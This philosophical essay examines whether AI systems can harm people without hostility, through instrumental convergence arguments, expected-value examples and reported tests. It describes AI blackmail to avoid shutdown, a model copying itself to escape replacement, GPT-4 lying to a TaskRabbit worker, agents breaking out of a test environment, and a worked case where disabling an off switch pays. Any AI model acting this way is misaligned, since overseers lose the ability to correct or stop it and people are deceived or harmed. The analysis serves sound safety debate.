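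This is a plausible explanation of the email, but one scenario can't show whether a model is playing a part or has a standing motive. A standing motive should also appear in settings that don't suggest it. Researchers could take out the affair and the grieving colleagues, and give the model a dull job with some less obvious way to hurt the person replacing it. They could also convince the model that it will be replaced whatever it does, which would make the threat pointless. A model that only wanted to stay in use should then not send the email, while a spiteful one might send it anyway. A model acting out a thriller could do either, depending on what it thought the plot required.

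Some evidence suggests that bad behaviour can spread beyond one kind of scenario. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and others, in which training models on insecure computer code made them misbehave much more broadly. That is harder to explain by the plot of a single prompt, because the training changed the model itself. The models may have learned to play a villain in general rather than to hate anyone. But the more situations a model plays the villain in, the less that role differs from a motive of its own.

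Even a temporary role can do harm, because the executive who receives the email is just as frightened. Boudry agrees and says this is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

### Whether present AIs fear death

Boudry claims more broadly that AIs have nothing like an animal's fear of death. An animal's goals last its whole life and nearly all depend on staying alive, whereas a program's goals are narrow and temporary. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, and no chatbot tries to stop you from closing the conversation. Boudry recommends that designers keep it that way by making an AI pursue a goal only while it is running and always subject to new instructions.

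The chess program is a poor test, however. It has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it, so it would not resist even if it preferred to keep playing. A system that has information about its coming shutdown and can act on it is a better test, and in the blackmail scenario Claude acted to prevent its shutdown. Boudry's recommendation also describes what designers should do. They can write a chess program's goal into its code, but a language model gets most of its tendencies from training, and its designers have to test it afterwards to identify them.

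Boudry also argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model's deception is only apparent, because the model has no interests for it to serve. He contrasts a moth, whose false eyespots help its genes to spread, with a model, whose future doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his view that companies retrain models that deceive. He also confuses where a motive came from with whether an agent has it. A boy in a feuding family may learn to hate the neighbours by copying his parents. He still hates them, even though his hatred has no evolutionary history of its own and may only harm him.

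None of this shows that any present AI is afraid. The blackmail could have been role-play, and a model's complaints about dying are weak evidence of fear when it was trained on so many human ones. Boudry may well be right that today's systems have no fear of death, but his critics' argument doesn't depend on fear. An agent with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't mind being off. One reader replied to Boudry's essay by pointing to July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader didn't think the agents felt any malice or fear, only that they were very good at pursuing a goal.

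## Whether goals alone can lead a mind without hostility to do harm

An agent can harm people without being hostile to them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that the agents involved seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer in their evaluation worked.

A woman might flood her neighbour's field out of spite, but she could also do it without any. She might want him to sell her the field cheaply. This is proactive aggression, because she means to harm him, even if she would rather have got the land some other way. Or she might be draining her own land, without caring or even knowing where the water goes. That is not aggression, but it still ruins his crop.

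### Why different goals might lead to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with harmless goals could still be harmful. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to protect themselves, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

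The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea but thought the word "drive" was misleading. Most people have a good reason to fill in a tax return, he points out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. It says that agents with very different final goals, the things they want for their own sake, would pursue some of the same means. The argument from this thesis to harm has four premises:

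1. An intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps the goal and has more resources.
3. An intelligent agent will therefore try to survive, keep its goal and get more resources.
4. People can threaten an agent or have resources it could use, so harming them will sometimes be its best plan.

If intelligence is an ability, the first premise is hard to deny. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. However, the premise is only that such minds are possible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

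The second premise depends on the goal. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources will delay the milk. Bostrom replies that even a modest goal can lead an agent to want more and more resources. An agent that had made the 32 paperclips it wanted could keep using extra resources to check that there were really 32. But he says it would do this only if checking had no relevant drawback and the agent had nothing better to do. An agent content with a 99% chance of success would have no reason to continue.

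The premise also depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose an agent makes one paperclip a day, and each night there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off for good. It could spend the first day disabling its off switch instead of making a paperclip. In a 10-day job, it would expect to make about 9.6 paperclips if it left the switch alone and 9 if it disabled it. In a 30-day job, it would expect to make about 26 if it left the switch alone and 29 if it disabled it. Disabling the switch yields more paperclips on average if the job lasts 15 days or longer.

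Philosophers have also questioned whether a rational agent must protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality, or skill in choosing means to one's ends, doesn't require this. If a student stops wanting to be a doctor and leaves medical school, she hasn't made a mistake about how to become one. But as long as she still wants to be a doctor, she has some reason to avoid anything that would change her mind. Bostrom accepts that an agent might sometimes change its own goals on purpose, for example to make itself keep its promises so that others will trade with it.

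Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers one account based on probability and one based on fit, and concludes that accepting either weakens the support for the frightening conclusions. The paperclip example doesn't settle that dispute, but the agent in it has an ordinary reason to stay switched on, because it wants more paperclips.

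### What an agent with random goals would do

The third premise assumes that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to have. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

To see what does follow, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about her desires. D(W) is how well satisfied she would be if the world turned out to be W, and P_A(W) is how likely W is if she chooses act A. Her expected utility for A is

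$$\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$$

and she chooses the act for which this is highest. Gallow draws her desires at random, with no bias towards any world, and makes her satisfaction with one world independent of her satisfaction with any other. He then proves that for any two acts in a single decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. If one act is "take over the world" and the other is "carry on calculating pi", the odds are even.

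With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. If her satisfaction with each world follows the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, then her expected utility for act A has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

If an act has only one possible outcome, its expected utility has a standard deviation of σ. With four equally likely outcomes, the standard deviation is half that, because good and bad outcomes average out. An act whose expected utility varies more is more likely to rank first, but also more likely to rank last. In Gallow's illustration, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three acts and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. But he sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving her own mind leaves less to chance than other acts, and it may well leave more.

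When Sia makes a series of choices, Gallow finds two more tendencies. The first is to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose either a or b if she keeps her present desires, but will choose a if she changes them. That gives three possible outcomes, and if how much she wants each one is drawn at random from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that her favourite is one in which she keeps her desires. The second tendency is to keep her options open. If she is offered five prizes, one a day, and can take only one, the first has a one-in-five chance of being her favourite, so she waits four times out of five.

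This second tendency sounds like a desire for power or survival, but Gallow's example of Russian roulette shows that it can lead to neither. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. If she can play up to nine rounds, she has ten possible plans, and only one begins with the safe option. If she were equally likely to follow each plan, she would play at least one round 90% of the time.

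Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". His proofs undermine any attempt to predict catastrophe from intelligence alone. They are less reassuring about machines that people might actually build, because nobody would give a machine random desires. Sia can care about her choices themselves, so she might dislike interrupting her calculations even if the interruption would let her calculate more digits later. A machine with the goal of curing a disease or making money cares mainly about the result and has to be in working order to produce it, so it would not risk being destroyed just to have more decisions to make.

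Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He also gives an agent random goals, but they concern only final outcomes. He concludes that power is useful for most such goals, but that this often won't help us predict what the agent will do, because its options can't always be ranked by power unless we know what it wants. For example, a laboratory and a fleet of ships are useful for different things, and neither obviously gives its owner more power. The usefulness of power is a better guide to what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because it could then have both the laboratory and the ships.

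An agent that seeks power may still not want it enough to destroy its rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such agents to nation-states, which seek power but usually give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. This matters for the fourth premise because how much harm an agent will do depends on what else it cares about.

### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019, Zador and LeCun published an argument that machines would lack the urge to dominate that evolution gave us, then debated it with other researchers on Facebook. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. Russell emphasised that the robot needs neither hatred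 nor a survival instinct to do this.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off first. Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.99 on average, and pressing the button is worth 1. LeCun thought that only a very stupid designer would leave the robot without a penalty for harming people. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.02 for harming anyone, pressing the button is worth only 0.98, so the robot leaves the person alone. Zador objected that killing people is risky for the robot, because others might retaliate. If there is a 5% chance that they destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, pressing the button is worth 0.95, so the robot would leave the person alone even without a penalty.

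Both replies work in the example, but neither works for every robot. A penalty for harming people prevents only the harms the designer thought to include. It would stop the robot from attacking the person but not from locking the kitchen door. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. The risk of retaliation would deter a robot only while people could still retaliate.

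LeCun gave other reasons for optimism. He argued that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once the coffee arrives. He also said that people can update a machine's objectives when something goes wrong, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks, and that they could build specialised machines to stop a dangerous one. Russell thought the Facebook example supported his own argument, because clever people had given a powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction.

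But Facebook's software did nothing to stop its owners from changing it. If the second and third premises are right, a more capable agent with a long-term goal would have a reason to resist correction, so LeCun can't assume that people will manage to correct it. His best answer is to limit the agent's goals in advance, which is compatible with Omohundro's claim that the tendencies appear unless designers counteract them. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how reliably designers can do this. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested during the exchange that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

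LeCun also claimed that goals adopted as a means to something else motivate behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones, and again cited the mostly solitary orangutans as evidence. But a means can matter as much as the end it serves. Someone who needs a daily injection to stay alive will go to great lengths to get it, even if they don't enjoy injections. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* criticizes the participants for never identifying the right question, which is how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, given the agent's surroundings and what we believe about its goals.

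### Attacking out of fear

So far, the agent has harmed people for what it could gain. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three main causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. A mind without hostility could have all three reasons to attack. It might not enjoy glory, but a reputation for strength would still be useful if it frightened others away.

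Distrust is the most troubling of the three because it can cause a fight between two sides that both want peace. For example, two villages might each have to decide tonight whether to attack the other. The table shows how well a village does.

| | The other village waits | The other village attacks |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 10 | −10 |
| It attacks | 8 | 2 |

Peace is the best result for both villages. Even a successful surprise attack is worth only 8, so neither would attack if it were sure the other would wait. But if q is the chance that the other village attacks, waiting is worth 10 − 20q on average and attacking is worth 8 − 6q. Attacking is better whenever q is above 1/7, or about 14%.

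Now suppose each village thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is hostile and will attack regardless. That alone isn't enough to justify an attack. But a peaceful village might also attack out of fear. If each village puts the chance of a peaceful neighbour doing so at 5%, the total chance of being attacked is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, which is just enough to justify attacking. If each also realises that the other has made the same calculation, its reason to attack becomes much stronger. Both attack and end up with 2 instead of 10, although neither was hostile.

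Reliable information can remove the reason to attack. If inspectors convinced each village that the chance of an attack was only 5%, waiting would be worth 9 and attacking 7.7. A promise of peace would not be enough, because a village planning an attack would make the same promise. Bostrom suggests that artificial agents might have an advantage, since they could adopt the goal of honouring an agreement and let others verify this. It would be difficult, though, to prove that the goal an agent showed others was the one it acted on.

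Defence can work even when trust is impossible. Suppose walls raise the payoff of a village that is attacked while waiting from −10 to 2, the same as if both villages had attacked. If the chance of an attack is q, waiting is then worth 10 − 8q and attacking is worth at most 8 − 6q. Waiting is therefore better unless an attack is certain, in which case it is at least as good. A wall also reassures the neighbours more than an army would, because an army can attack them.

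Retaliation helps less. If each village could always hit back, reducing the value of a surprise attack from 8 to 2, attacking would be worthwhile only when q was above 40%. But a village has to convince others that it would retaliate, and they may mistake its threats for preparations to attack. *Honor in the Wild* analysed a survey of more than 25,000 adolescents in over 1,300 school classes. In classes where more pupils were committed to retaliating, a pupil's own commitment was less strongly linked to violence, as we would expect if pupils deterred each other. But the deterrent effect would have had to be unrealistically strong to bring violence back to the average level.

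### Experiments with artificial agents

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind showed that artificial agents can learn to attack without any reward for attacking. They had two agents collect apples in a simple video game, where each could fire a beam that put the other out of play for a while. Firing earned nothing, but it left more apples for the agent that fired. The agents mostly ignored each other when apples were plentiful but learned to fire often when apples were scarce.

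The researchers also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Agents with larger networks attacked more in the apple game but cooperated more in another game, where two wolves did better by catching their prey together. So a greater capacity to learn made the agents better at whatever their game rewarded, but not consistently more or less aggressive.

Those agents learned by trial and error over many games. A language model usually gets its goal in words, so an experimenter's instructions can strongly influence its behavior. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives two examples of tests that became famous through accounts that left out the instructions.

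In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. The researchers had told it to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and reminded it what to do when it lost track. The model came up with the excuse about its eyesight but not the whole scheme, although people have told the story as if it had. This is a small example of deception as a means to a goal, in a set-up that already involved a false identity.

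In the second, a chatbot learned that its operators would replace it and copied itself to another server. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and one of the founders of modern AI, told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot had done this and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran such a test, show that the researchers had told the model to advance renewable energy in the long term, at all costs, adding "Nothing else matters". Through a company email, they also told it that its replacement would not pursue that goal and explained how it might copy itself.

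These instructions make the test poor evidence of how a model would behave in ordinary use. Quanta concludes that the model cared about being shut down only because a human had told it to care. But the researchers had told it to care about renewable energy, not about itself. Copying itself was a means to that goal, though one they had made obvious. The test is therefore weak evidence that the model wished to live, but better evidence that a model can treat its own survival as useful to a goal.

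Hinton's explanation in Quanta relies on the same distinction. He argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals we gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that people don't behave like this. If you ask her for coffee, she doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop her. She is right that having a subgoal doesn't mean pursuing it without limit. But on the way to the coffee shop, she would probably step out of the path of a bus, and that would make sense even if she cared only about the coffee. Hinton's argument makes it plausible that an agent will take easy steps to survive, but it doesn't show that the agent will take difficult or violent ones.

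The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo doubts that survival can be a subgoal at all. In his view, to care about surviving, a machine would need something like a living body, which stays in existence only by constantly maintaining itself. A machine like that might refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky. A language model has nothing at stake, because what it writes makes no difference to whether it continues to exist. Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to care about one's own existence, but a guided missile can dodge interceptors, presumably without caring about itself.

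### A peaceful mind among aggressors

If aggression doesn't require hostility, a mind that never harmed anyone would need not only a mild temper but also a refusal to do harm even when it would serve its goals. It would also have to give up threatening to retaliate, since a threat of harm counts as aggression here. This would make it vulnerable to others willing to do harm, much as the Mouse strategy was in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation.

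Suppose a challenger gains 2 if its target gives way and loses 10 if its target fights. A challenge is then worth making when the chance of a fight is below one in six. If everyone knows that a mind has no means of fighting, the chance is zero and any such challenger will attack. A mind that could fight but refuses is safer at first, because others don't know that it will refuse, but they will eventually learn this from its record. If challengers start out treating every probability of a fight as equally plausible, then after five attacks without a fight they should put the chance at one in seven, which is low enough to make a sixth attack worthwhile.

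Peaceful individuals can make violence around them more common. *Honor in the Wild* describes Elijah Anderson's research in deprived urban neighbourhoods, where some children gained status by finding others to challenge. Children whose parents had taught them not to fight were easy targets, so having more of them may have increased the violence.

A mind that refuses to fight can still protect itself by hiding, building walls or making itself too useful to destroy. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that an artificial mind could also spread copies of itself over a wide area, so that losing one would matter less. Or it could rely on someone else to stop attackers, as Hobbes proposed with a ruler strong enough to keep everyone in order. A pacifist in a well-policed city may be as safe as anyone else, but that safety depends on the police being willing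 to use force.

A mind would be less intelligent if it couldn't think about force, but not if it merely lacked weapons. Planning a bank robbery takes much the same knowledge as protecting a bank, so a mind that couldn't work out how to attack would also be bad at seeing an attack coming. A mind that can plan the robbery but refuses to carry it out keeps this ability, and can learn and solve problems as well as one that would rob the bank, although refusing may lose it money or even its life.
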